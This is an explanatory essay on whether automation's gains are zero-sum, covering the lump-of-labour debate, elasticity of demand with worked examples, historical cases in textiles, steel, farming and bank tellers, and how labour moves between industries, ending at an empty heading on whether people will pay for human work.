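# Why the gains from technology need not be zero-sum: how automation can raise output, jobs and wages, and when it does not

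## What "zero-sum" and "a fixed amount of work" mean

A situation is zero-sum when one party can gain only what another loses, because the total is fixed. Poker is zero-sum, since whatever one player wins, the others lose. Trade usually is not, because both sides can end up better off. People have argued for more than two centuries about which of these automation resembles. Automation means a machine taking over a task that people performed. A task is one activity within a job, so software can do a bookkeeper's adding up without doing the rest of the job. If an economy held only a fixed amount of work, every task that went to a machine would leave less for people. Most economists reject that premise. They argue that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, and somebody has to produce those things.

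So far, history has supported the reply. The economist Daniel Susskind (2025) points out in *The Economics of Work and Technology* that the spinning jenny, the power loom and the cash machine did not leave behind large pools of unemployed workers. Whether AI will fit this pattern became a heated public dispute in 2026.

In May of that year, David George (2026), a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused the pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay for the firm, George argues that human wants have no limit, so when an important input gets cheap, people do more with it and think of new things to want. Farming employed roughly a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017, yet farm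 output almost tripled over that time, and the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. Rob Atkinson (2025) had made the same accusation some months earlier in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, adding that the money saved by automation returns to the economy because people spend what they gain from higher wages, higher profits and lower prices.

George's firm has billions invested in AI companies, which would suffer if the public came to see AI as destroying jobs. Nick Lichtenberg (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* and adds, fairly, that it does not make the argument wrong.

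Some people accused of assuming a fixed amount of work do not believe the amount is fixed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls facing this charge after predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He grants that there is no fixed lump of labour. Earlier machines covered a small part of what people can do, so displaced workers could move to other work, but he worries that AI may also be good at the new jobs that would normally appear. He thinks annual growth of 10 to 20 percent may be possible and that human wages may be very low, so he is not treating total output as fixed either.

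Teddy Tawil's 2026 survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The AI Labor Debate*, traces the disagreement to two questions: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear. Neither question depends on whether the amount of work is fixed.

### Where the accusation comes from

The accusation was made before it had a name. Angry Bear's *‘A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed’*, a post on an economics blog, describes a 1780 pamphlet on cotton machines, signed "A Friend of the Poor" and probably written by Dorning Rasbotham, who supported the machines. According to EconoSpeak (2011), another economics blog, the pamphlet attributed to doubters the false view that there was only "a certain quantity of labour to be performed".

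Forty years later the clergyman and economist Thomas Chalmers defended something close to that view. In the passage that EconoSpeak reprints, he held that the quantity of work does not grow much merely because labour becomes cheaper. This is a better claim than the one Rasbotham mocked. It concerns how strongly employers respond to a lower wage, and it may be true only in some trades. Where it is true, extra workers can still find jobs, but only after a steep fall in pay.

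David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, also came to think that machinery could be "injurious to the labouring class" (quoted in Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, 2025). He worried about what would happen to circulating capital, the money employers spend on wages among other things, once they replaced workers with machines. As The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) recounts, the prediction did not come true, yet in 1989 Paul Samuelson returned to the reasoning in a paper titled "Ricardo Was Right".

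In a 2017 talk quoted by EconoSpeak (2018), Susskind said that David Schloss, a British economist, coined the name in 1892. Schloss had come across a dock worker who felt guilty about using a machine to make washers, the small metal discs that sit under screws, because he thought he was taking work from his mates. In the rest of Susskind's story, which Angry Bear reproduces, the machine makes washers cheaper, so people buy more of them and there is more work for his mates after all.

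Some writers dispute this history. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* argues that the "theory" of a fixed lump was Schloss's caricature of working men, not an attempt to find out what they thought. In his 2007 article *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (abstract reprinted by EconoSpeak, 2014), Tom Walker finds the explanations of the fallacy inconsistent with one another and doubts that the charge is authentic. The idea of a fixed total is still false, but these objections suggest some care before attributing it to an opponent. The dock worker may have been right about his own dock, if it needed a set number of washers that month.

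John Maynard Keynes, often cited as a cautionary example, warned in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) of "technological unemployment", which arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. This definition compares two rates and doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. Keynes thought the problem was temporary. He predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work fifteen hours a week. George takes the failure of that last forecast as proof that work expands to fill the space. But Keynes based the forecast on a guess that people would eventually have their basic needs met and prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer, though he allowed that the wish to outdo one's neighbours might be insatiable. The guess has turned out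 badly so far, but the error was about what people want rather than arithmetic.

### Four claims, and an island where only one holds

The claim that automation is not zero-sum can mean that total output grows, that the amount of work is not fixed and so work remains for people, that wages rise, or that everyone gains. George's essay asserts all four: that technology will raise total output, that there is no fixed amount of work, that "productivity gains should increase demand for labor, because labor becomes more valuable", and that the service industries that grew up around the newly rich "left everyone better off".

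In George's example of travel agents, the evidence bears differently on each. Travel agency payrolls in the United States are about half what they were in 2000. The share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000, which supports the claim that work remains. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the overall average to 99 percent, so the agents who stayed seem to have done well, although the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left. The figures don't cover the earnings of those who left.

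A small invented example shows that output can grow while the other three claims fail. It relies on the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour. In a competitive market, the wage equals this marginal product. If an employer pays more than the last worker adds, it loses money on that worker. If it pays less, a rival can offer slightly more, hire the worker away and still profit, and the bidding continues until the wage equals what the worker adds.

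On an imaginary island that grows only grain, several farm owners compete for ten equally able workers. The first worker adds 15 sacks a week, the second 14, and so on down to the tenth, who adds 6, because the best land fills up first. Together they harvest 105 sacks a week. Any of the ten could be the last one hired, so each earns what the tenth adds, 6 sacks. Each could instead live by fishing, which yields the equivalent of 5 sacks a week, but nobody does because farm work pays more.

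Then the owners buy machines that produce 60 sacks on their own, after upkeep, and take over the tasks where an extra worker was most useful. Each worker now adds two sacks fewer than before: 13 for the first, 5 for the ninth, 4 for the tenth. Nobody will farm for 4 when fishing brings 5, so one worker leaves and the other nine earn 5.

| | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly harvest (sacks) | 105 | 141 |
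| Farm jobs | 10 | 9 |
| Wage (sacks) | 6 | 5 |
| Owners' income (sacks) | 45 | 96 |
| Labour share | 57% | 32% |

The harvest is a third larger, but there are fewer jobs, the wage is lower and all ten workers are poorer. The number of jobs could fall because it was not fixed.

The labour share in the last row is the part of total income that goes to workers. It can fall while wages rise if total income grows enough. If the harvest had reached 300 sacks, a 32 percent share would have given the workers 96 sacks, up from the 60 they started with.

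The island example also shows that "productivity" can mean either average output per worker or marginal product, the output added by one more worker. Average output per farm worker rises by about half, from 10.5 sacks to 15.7, but the wage follows the marginal product, which falls. Tawil gives a similar example from a shop, where four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Average productivity rises, but employment falls because the kiosks create too little new work. George's argument that higher productivity makes labour more valuable holds only if the marginal product rises.

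Whether the wage rises depends on the machine. An input is a complement to labour if more of it raises the output an extra worker adds, and a substitute if more of it lowers that output. The island's machines are substitutes. Machines that needed people to operate them might have raised the tenth worker's contribution from 6 sacks to 8, and the wage would have risen to 8 too. Most real technologies are partly substitutes and partly complements. They take over some tasks (economists call this displacement) and create new tasks for people (reinstatement), and either effect can be larger.

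This is not a forecast, because the island has one product, no new industries, and owners who do nothing with their 96 sacks a week. Real owners would want cooks and boatbuilders. George answers the worry about concentrated wealth in this way when he argues that the rich have to spend their money somewhere. That spending could pull the wage back above 6, but only if the owners bought things that people make, and not mostly more machines.

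Atkinson also objects that competition stops employers from keeping all the savings. If they could, Atkinson writes, they would pay ten cents an hour. This is true, but competition only keeps pay from falling below the marginal product. The island's wage falls because the marginal product falls, even though the owners compete for workers throughout.

### Gains that could be shared

Economists have two standards for calling a change an improvement. The strict one, named after Vilfredo Pareto, requires that somebody gains and nobody loses. Almost no large technology meets it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser one, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. It requires that the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never actually compensate them.

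The change on the island passes this test. The owners gain 51 sacks a week and the ten workers lose one each, so the owners could give every worker a sack and still be 41 ahead. The change passes even if the owners keep everything and the workers stay poorer. The test also assumes that moving the money costs nothing, while real taxes and benefits have costs.

"Everyone better off" is a strict claim, but the evidence usually given for it supports only the looser kind. In his essay, George counts about a million bookkeeping jobs lost to the spreadsheet and about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs gained. That is a net increase in jobs, but to know whether everyone gained, we would need to know what happened to the bookkeepers. George concedes there will be "painful transitions" and backs retraining, which makes sense only if some people stand to lose without help.

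### What the charge leaves open

Susskind calls overuse of the accusation the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". Even if the amount of work grows, machines can do the additional work. In an example of his quoted by HRM Online, satellite navigation makes human drivers better at their job today, but in future it will make driverless cars more efficient. More driving will then get done, but none of the extra work will go to human drivers. Amodei describes AI as a "general labor substitute", which extends the point from driving to most of what people do.

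Even when the new work does go to people, the charge does not address how much it pays. *Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts*, an essay co-written by Seyed M. Hosseini, explains that in a flexible labour market, weaker demand for workers need not cause unemployment. Wages fall until hiring is worthwhile again, and people stop working only when they are better off with an alternative, such as benefits or leisure. A country with little support for the jobless could therefore keep nearly everyone employed at very low pay. The essay adds that globalisation and computers hurt workers largely by lowering real wages, not by causing mass unemployment. Susskind notes that large groups of workers saw their real wages fall in the early twenty-first century, when the prevailing theory held that technology raised everyone's wages.

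So the number of people in work is a weak test of whether workers share in the gains. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind argues that some tasks would be left for people even if machines were better at all of them, but he warns that we can't infer from this whether the work would pay enough to live on. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it might not.

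Schloss's example of the washers has the same gap. For the dock worker's mates to gain, the machine has to lower the price, buyers have to respond with many more orders, and those extra orders have to go to the mates rather than to a second machine.

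## When cheaper output creates more jobs in the same industry

The dock worker's mates could keep their jobs only if orders for washers grew at least as fast as the number each worker could make. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1. When demand is elastic enough, an industry can automate much of its work and still hire more people.

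### How elastic demand has to be

The number of workers an industry needs is the quantity it sells divided by the output of each worker, so employment rises only if sales grow faster than productivity. Now suppose that labour is the only cost, that the wage does not change, and that competition makes firms pass every saving on to customers. If each worker produces 1 percent more, the labour in each unit costs about 1 percent less and the price falls by about 1 percent. Sales then rise by 1 percent times the elasticity. Subtracting the growth in productivity gives the condition that the economist James Bessen (2018) derives in *AI and Jobs*:

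*change in employment = (elasticity − 1) × growth in productivity*

This formula works for small changes, but the effects of larger ones compound. Suppose productivity doubles, so the price halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level (2 to the power 1.5). Each unit takes half as much labour, so the industry needs 41 percent more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level and employment falls by 29 percent. With an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same.

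When labour is the only cost, everything customers spend on a product goes to wages. If demand is elastic, they spend more on the product in total when its price falls, and if the wage stays the same, the extra money pays for more workers.

Most products also have costs other than labor, which makes the condition stricter. Suppose a chair costs 10 dollars to make, half of it wages and half wood. If the carpenters become twice as productive, the wages in each chair fall to 2.50 dollars, but the wood still costs 5, so the price falls by a quarter rather than half. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 percent, but each chair takes half as much labor, so employment falls by 23 percent.

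If labour makes up a share *s* of the cost and the other costs per unit stay the same, a 1 percent rise in productivity lowers the price by *s* percent, so employment rises only if the elasticity is greater than 1/*s*. This threshold is 2 for the chair and 5 for a product where wages are a fifth of the cost. It rises as automation reduces labour's share of the cost. Once the carpenters are twice as productive, wages make up a third of the chair's cost, and the next small improvement creates jobs only if the elasticity is above 3.

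All of this assumes that firms pass on their savings. If they keep all the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall, customers buy no more than before, and a doubling of productivity halves employment however elastic demand is. If a 1 percent fall in costs lowers the price by only half a percent, demand has to be twice as elastic for employment to grow. Even a firm without rivals has some reason to cut its price when its costs fall, since it can sell more, but competition makes a price cut much more likely. The owners will spend or invest the profit they keep, which may create jobs elsewhere but not for the carpenters.

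The condition also assumes that people still do part of the work. If machines do all of it, extra sales create no jobs for people in that occupation. Complete automation of an occupation used to be rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

The condition also does not cover pay, because it holds the wage fixed. An industry can add jobs while some of its existing workers do very badly, as Britain's handloom weavers did when factories took over weaving.

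### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen used this reasoning to explain a puzzle in American manufacturing. Cotton textiles, steel and cars all became far more productive over many decades, and for most of that time these industries added workers. Then they began to lose jobs, even though productivity was still rising. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steelmaking.

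Buyers responded differently to falling prices in the years when employment in textiles and steel was rising than in the years when it was falling. The speed of automation does not explain the shift, because productivity grew at similar rates in both periods, as Bessen points out in a shorter account of the work. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Early in that century, the average adult had one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and did not want much more cloth, even though it kept getting cheaper.

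Bessen models this with an idea that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. People have many uses for a product, some worth more to them than others, and they buy it for every use that is worth more than the price. When stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it save money, and other people start paving roads with it.

An invented example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from 0 to 10 dollars a yard, and labour is the only cost, so the price halves each time productivity doubles.

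| Price per yard | Share of uses worth buying for | Labour per yard | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20% | 1 | 100 |
| $4 | 60% | 1/2 | 150 |
| $2 | 80% | 1/4 | 100 |
| $1 | 90% | 1/8 | 56 |

At 8 dollars, cloth is too expensive for most uses, so halving the price triples sales. At 2 dollars, people already buy it for most uses, so halving the price adds only an eighth to sales. Bessen proves that demand is elastic above a certain price and inelastic below it for several common distributions of value, including the even spread used here and the bell curve.

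For the real industries, Bessen assumed a lognormal distribution, in which most uses have fairly low value and a few are worth a great deal, and fitted it to consumption per person. The elasticities at either end of the data were:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

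Under the simple formula, a 10 percent rise in productivity would have increased cotton employment by about 11 percent in 1810 and cut it by about 10 percent in 1995. Bessen then combined the demand estimates with figures for population, imports, productivity and working hours to predict the number of production workers. The predictions match actual employment fairly well over long periods, but not during the Great Depression or, for cars, the Second World War. Foreign competition pushed employment below the predicted level in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

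A common rival explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. This fits the decline in textile jobs but not the earlier boom, when people bought far more cloth as their incomes rose. Prices also changed much more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the real price of cotton fell roughly a thousandfold. The last two figures suggest that cotton producers passed most of their savings on to buyers over the long run. In steel, too, prices fell about as much as productivity rose.

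The evidence is good for these three industries, but it does not show that others will follow the same path. The demand curves explain over 98 percent of the variation in consumption, though a flexible curve will often fit a series that rises smoothly and then levels off. The model also leaves out close substitutes. If a rival product gets much cheaper, people may stop buying the old one even if its own price falls too, which is roughly what happened to the services of bank tellers.

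### Bank tellers, cash machines and the iPhone

Bank tellers, who serve customers at the counter, were for years the favourite example of workers whose jobs survived automation. US Vice President J. D. Vance used them to play down fears about AI, telling an interviewer that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, agrees that cash machines did not eliminate teller jobs, but argues that Vance left out the later losses caused by the iPhone.

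Banks had a strong reason to install cash machines, because a transaction cost 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller. They could pass the saving on through lower fees or keep it. The United States had about 31 cash machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000. Even so, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015).

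The usual explanation, which Oks quotes from the economist David Autor, is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004 (from 21 to about 13, according to Oks), but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Tellers counted less cash and spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

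These numbers are less impressive than the usual account. If a bank has 1.4 times as many branches and two thirds as many tellers in each, it has about 93 percent of the tellers it started with. On these rounded figures, the new branches made up for most, but not all, of the teller jobs lost at existing branches. Tellers also became a smaller share of the workforce, because other occupations grew faster. Regulators were loosening the limits on opening branches at the same time, so some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines.

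The number of full-time tellers then fell, by Oks's figures, from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Cash machines had been widespread for years by then, so Oks blames the iPhone, which Apple launched in 2007 and which let people bank through an app. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has fallen by nearly 30 percent since. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

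Other counts show a smaller fall. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts more than 340,000 remaining teller jobs, down nearly 30 percent since 2010. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 tellers for 1970 and about 600,000 for 2010. Vance's comparison with the early days of the cash machine may be right or wrong depending on who is counted, but all the sources that cover the years since 2010 show a large drop.

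The phone may not be the only cause of the decline either. Online banking had existed since the 1990s, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* links the decline to the general move to online banking. But Bank of America's chief executive singled out the iPhone as a "game changer".

Oks argues that the cash machine took over tasks inside a system built around branches, and that banks found other work for tellers as long as customers kept visiting. Mobile banking removed the reason to visit. Oks therefore expects AI to displace few workers, and to bring disappointing productivity gains, while companies fit it into jobs designed for people. The main threat to jobs would come later, from firms organised around AI from the start. Adam Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, likewise describes AI as "still in an ATM phase".

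The cash machine made branch banking cheaper, and customers used more of it. Banking by phone was better than using a branch, so customers wanted less branch banking at any price. Even an accurate estimate of elasticity, meaning how much customers respond to cheaper branches, would not have predicted that drop in demand.

Still, Oks goes too far in writing that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers. Large numbers of American textile and steel workers lost their jobs while mills kept making cloth and steel. Trade explains some of those losses, but Bessen attributes most of them to technology and changing demand. Once buyers have enough of a product, ordinary improvements in productivity will eliminate jobs.

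### Fertilizer, coal and lawyers

A technology can reduce employment without automating anything. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, gives the example of fertilizer. It makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, which fits the usual definition of augmentation. But people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so as each worker grows more food, a country needs fewer farm workers.

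Suppose that fertilizer raises output per worker by 30 percent and that the elasticity of demand for food is 0.2 (both numbers are invented). If labour is the only cost, people buy about 5 percent more food, and farm employment falls by 19 percent. A single farm, or a small country that exports its harvest, could do much better by taking customers from other farms, which would then lose more than 19 percent of their jobs.

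Within one industry, the same gain in productivity can add or remove jobs, depending on demand. In this respect, Tadepalli is right to conclude that whether a tool helps workers depends on the economy and not on the tool. But the technology's design also matters, because when a machine does the whole job, higher demand for the product does not create more of that work for people.

Tadepalli calls the fertilizer example the Jevons paradox in reverse. The paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would not save coal. Each task took less coal, but people found so many new uses for the cheaper steam power that Britain burned more in total. The arithmetic is the same as for employment, with coal in place of labour. If fuel is the main cost of steam power and demand for steam power is elastic, using coal more efficiently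 increases the total amount burned.

In April 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, predicted a "Jevons employment effect" in law, accounting and consulting. Slok expects that as AI makes these services cheaper, the market for them will grow enough that they employ more people. Jake Angelo (2026) reports the prediction in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, but questions whether it is safe. Clients may already be getting most of the legal memos and financial models they want. Growth may also fail to help the people whose work the software took over. Accounting as a whole grew, but the gains went to a smaller number of highly qualified accountants rather than to the bookkeepers.

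The comparison with coal is also weak because expanding steam power still required coal, however efficient the engines, while a law firm with better AI might serve more clients without hiring more lawyers. The effect on jobs therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When machines get cheaper, firms use them in place of workers, which reduces employment, but also sell more at lower prices, which raises it. Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle (2026) model both effects in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*. In their model, cheaper machines raise the demand for workers in an occupation if the elasticity of demand is larger than the elasticity of substitution, and lower it if the elasticity of demand is smaller.

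*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 5 to illustrate easy substitution and 0.5 to illustrate difficult substitution. If AI could replace lawyers as easily as the higher value implies, an elasticity of demand of 2, which is high for most services, would be far too low to save their jobs. At 0.5, even somewhat inelastic demand would be enough to save them. The Jevons paradox is therefore possible but not guaranteed, as *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) also warns when discussing the use of AI to evaluate work.

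### Estimates for services that AI makes cheaper

The broadest recent set of estimates comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer. For *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), Alex Martin Richmond gave one of the company's models a description of what each of more than 900 occupations produces. He used the model to estimate how much more of that output customers would want over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent and the quality stayed the same.

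Demand was among the most elastic for the work of graphic designers and software developers. The elasticity was between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers, 0.7 for childcare workers, and 0.8 for home health aides. Richmond combined these figures with measures of how much of each job AI could do and how much the job still needs a person. About 12 percent of American jobs are in the group that could grow because of AI. Another 18 percent are at higher risk of automation in the short term, 24 percent may shrink as their tasks change, and 46 percent should see less change for now.

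Richmond says the elasticities are rough proxies generated by a language model and no substitute for causal evidence. The checks against published research are also loose. Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with the literature, but a study of Wisconsin teachers found an elasticity of 0.72, around twice the model's figure. The model was also told to expect a strong response where lower prices would unlock hidden demand, and a weak one where budgets, laws or emergencies fix the quantity, so its estimates are to a large extent a sensible economist's guesses.

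These results also depend on which AI model estimates the elasticities. A blog post, *Four AI futures for Turkey's workers* (2026), sorts Turkish jobs into similar groups and changes only the model that supplies the elasticities. The share of jobs that would grow with AI is 2.6 percent with OpenAI's GPT, 3.5 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 19.4 percent with Google's Gemini. One blog post is weak evidence, but a sevenfold range is a good reason not to rely on Richmond's 12 percent.

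Even if the elasticity of 1.5 is accurate, the 1/*s* rule means it creates jobs only where labour makes up more than two thirds of the cost, which excludes many services. Demand also depends on the price of the finished service. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* makes this point about companies that use AI to check work. The cost of running the model may fall sharply, but if fitting it into the company's systems and reviewing its results cost more than running it, the total hardly falls and companies will not order many more checks.

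Software is perhaps the most promising case, because when code costs less to produce, it becomes worthwhile to write small programs for one person or for a single afternoon's use. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes this possibility but leaves open whether demand will grow by a larger proportion than prices fall. Counting employed software developers is not enough to answer this, because many other things affect hiring.

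Some evidence comes from individual firms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI reduces demand for the occupations most exposed to it, but that firms adopting AI grow and hire enough to offset most of the loss. This is consistent with elastic demand, but demand for one firm's output is usually much more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, because a firm that cuts its prices can win customers from its competitors. This difference may also help explain why studies of industrial robots reach different results. Among those Bessen lists, one finds that firms adopting robots add workers, two find no effect on employment and another finds a negative effect.

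Even if demand for some of these services is elastic today, it may not stay that way. Bessen warned in 2018 that AI could make financial or health services so cheap that people would soon have as much of them as they wanted, and employment would then start to fall. Richmond allows for something similar. The elasticity of demand for cotton took more than a century to fall from 2.13 to nearly zero, so most weavers worked either while the industry was growing or while it was shrinking. If AI cuts the price of a service tenfold within a few years, the same workers could experience both the growth and the decline.

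## How savings in one industry become jobs in another

When food gets cheaper and people do not eat much more, they spend less on it. They can spend the savings on other things, and the businesses that sell those things may need more staff. Farm workers who lose their jobs because of fertilizer could find new ones at these businesses.

### A hundred workers and two industries

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each earning 100 dollars a week. Eighty of them make goods and 20 provide services, and each produces one unit a week. Labour is the only cost, so a unit of either sells for 100 dollars. Together the workers earn 10,000 dollars and spend 8,000 on goods and 2,000 on services.

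Then productivity in goods quadruples, but people want no more goods than before. Twenty workers can now make all 80 units, so the other 60 goods workers lose their jobs. The price of goods falls to 25 dollars, and the 80 units cost 2,000 dollars instead of 8,000. If people spend the 6,000 dollars they save on services, which still cost 100 dollars each, service firms need 60 more workers. All 100 workers then have jobs again, and the output of services has quadrupled, from 20 units to 80. A weekly wage used to buy 0.8 units of goods and 0.2 units of services, and now it buys 0.8 units of each.

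As with growth inside one industry, this works only if people do the extra work. If machines do it, services become cheaper too and buyers have money for a third product, but some industry still has to hire people. The 60 workers also have to be able to change industries. If only 30 of them can learn service work, those 30 may earn very good money while the rest have no job or a much worse one. Finally, buyers have to spend what they save, which they may not do straight away.

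The jobs can come back even if customers save nothing. Suppose the goods firms keep their price at 100 dollars and their owners take the 6,000 dollars as profit. If the owners spend it on services, they create the same 60 jobs. Output grows and there is still work for everyone, but the owners get all the extra services and real wages do not rise.

### A century of leaving the farm

American farming, which George also cites, is the standard historical case. In 1820, 72 percent of the workforce worked in agriculture, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States* (Carter, Gartner, Haines and colleagues, 2006). *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) puts the share at 41 percent in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Farm productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1999,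 faster than manufacturing productivity. As food took a smaller share of people's incomes, they had more to spend on other things, and former farm workers were available to produce them.

Some of the work moved from farms to other parts of the food industry. The American Farm Bureau Federation counts about 2.5 million jobs on farms today, but more than 24 million when it includes food factories, transport, grocery shops and restaurants. Farms now produce about a seventh of what agriculture, food and related industries add to US output, according to figures in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*.

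Agriculture's share of the workforce fell slowly over the twentieth century, by about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, the 60 workers in the example would take 150 years to change industry. A slow decline gives farmers time to retire and their children time to choose other work. Many families also kept the farm and took a second job. By 2002, 93 percent of farm households had income from outside the farm, and the average income of farm households, once below the national average, was nearly $8,000 above it. That average leaves out the families who had given up farming. The National Research Council's *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995) mentions "significant adjustment costs for communities and families".

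### Adding up the gains and losses

Farming is one industry in one country, and people often cite it because it turned out well. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, looked for the same pattern in 28 industries across 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. They measured technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. An industry's employment goes into that calculation, which could create a false link between productivity and jobs, so they used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries.

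They then estimated how employment changed over the following years in the industry itself, in the industries that buy from it and in those that sell to it. Finally, they estimated how much employment rises everywhere when higher productivity raises national income. Weighted by the size of each industry, the results were:

| Where the effect appears | Change in total employment per year |
|---|---|
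| The industry that became more productive | −0.22% |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35% |
| Industries that sell to it | +0.05% |
| All industries, through higher incomes | +0.30% |
| Net effect | +0.48% |

Over 37 years, the net effect is almost 20 percent more employment. The largest gain comes from business customers rather than households. When telephone service, freight or wholesale trade gets cheaper, the firms that use it can expand, and many of them are service firms with large staffs.

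Two economists who commented on the paper doubted that its estimates showed cause and effect. John Haltiwanger pointed out that measured productivity fell over the long run in 45 percent of the American industries, which is strange for a measure of technological progress. Richard Rogerson argued that other forces, such as growing trade, can change both productivity and employment, and to a different extent in each country. This objection most weakens the estimate of the income effect, because Autor and Salomons based it on how employment moves with national output, whatever caused the output to grow. Without the income effect, the net figure is still positive, at about 0.18 percent a year. But total factor productivity covers every kind of improvement, including many that automate nothing. The table is better evidence that losses in one industry can accompany gains elsewhere than of the exact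 size of either.

Autor and Salomons found no such recovery in the labour share, which fell in the industries that became more productive without an offsetting rise elsewhere. Their estimates imply a decline of about 6 percentage points over the period, from about 67 percent of income. Real hourly wages still rose by about 1.7 percent a year on average, though growth slowed from 2.5 percent in the 1970s to 1.1 percent in the 2000s.

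### Baumol's cost disease

In the two-industry example, the workers move to the industry where productivity has not improved. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, worked out what happens when this continues for a long time. In the best-known illustration, a string quartet needs the same four musicians and the same time to play Beethoven as it did two centuries ago, but musicians now earn far more. Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains that the quartet has to raise its pay or lose its cellist to a better-paid job. Since the musicians play no more concerts than before, each concert costs more.

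Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, though it is less harmful than the name suggests. In the example, the price of a unit of services has risen from one unit of goods to four, but it is still one week's wage. People can afford as many services as before, and more goods.

How many workers move depends on what people want as they get richer. Here is the same economy after goods productivity has quadrupled, under different assumptions about demand:

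| What buyers do | Goods workers | Service workers | Goods produced | Services produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the same quantity of goods and spend the rest on services | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Buy goods and services in the same proportion as before | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Spend the same share of income on each | 80 | 20 | 320 | 20 |

No workers move in the bottom row. Baumol expected services to employ a growing share of workers where people keep buying them despite the higher price, or want much more of them as incomes rise. He thought this was true of higher education and retailing. He expected other labour-intensive work, such as fine pottery, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes, to shrink into a luxury trade or disappear.

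The movement of workers also slows economic growth, because improvements in making goods add less to total output as more people move into work where productivity grows slowly. If goods productivity rises by 2 percent a year and people keep buying goods and services in the same proportion, as in the middle row, Baumol's formula gives total growth of 1.6 percent a year at the start. Growth falls to 1 percent after about 70 years, when half the workers provide services.

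### Will people pay for a human being?

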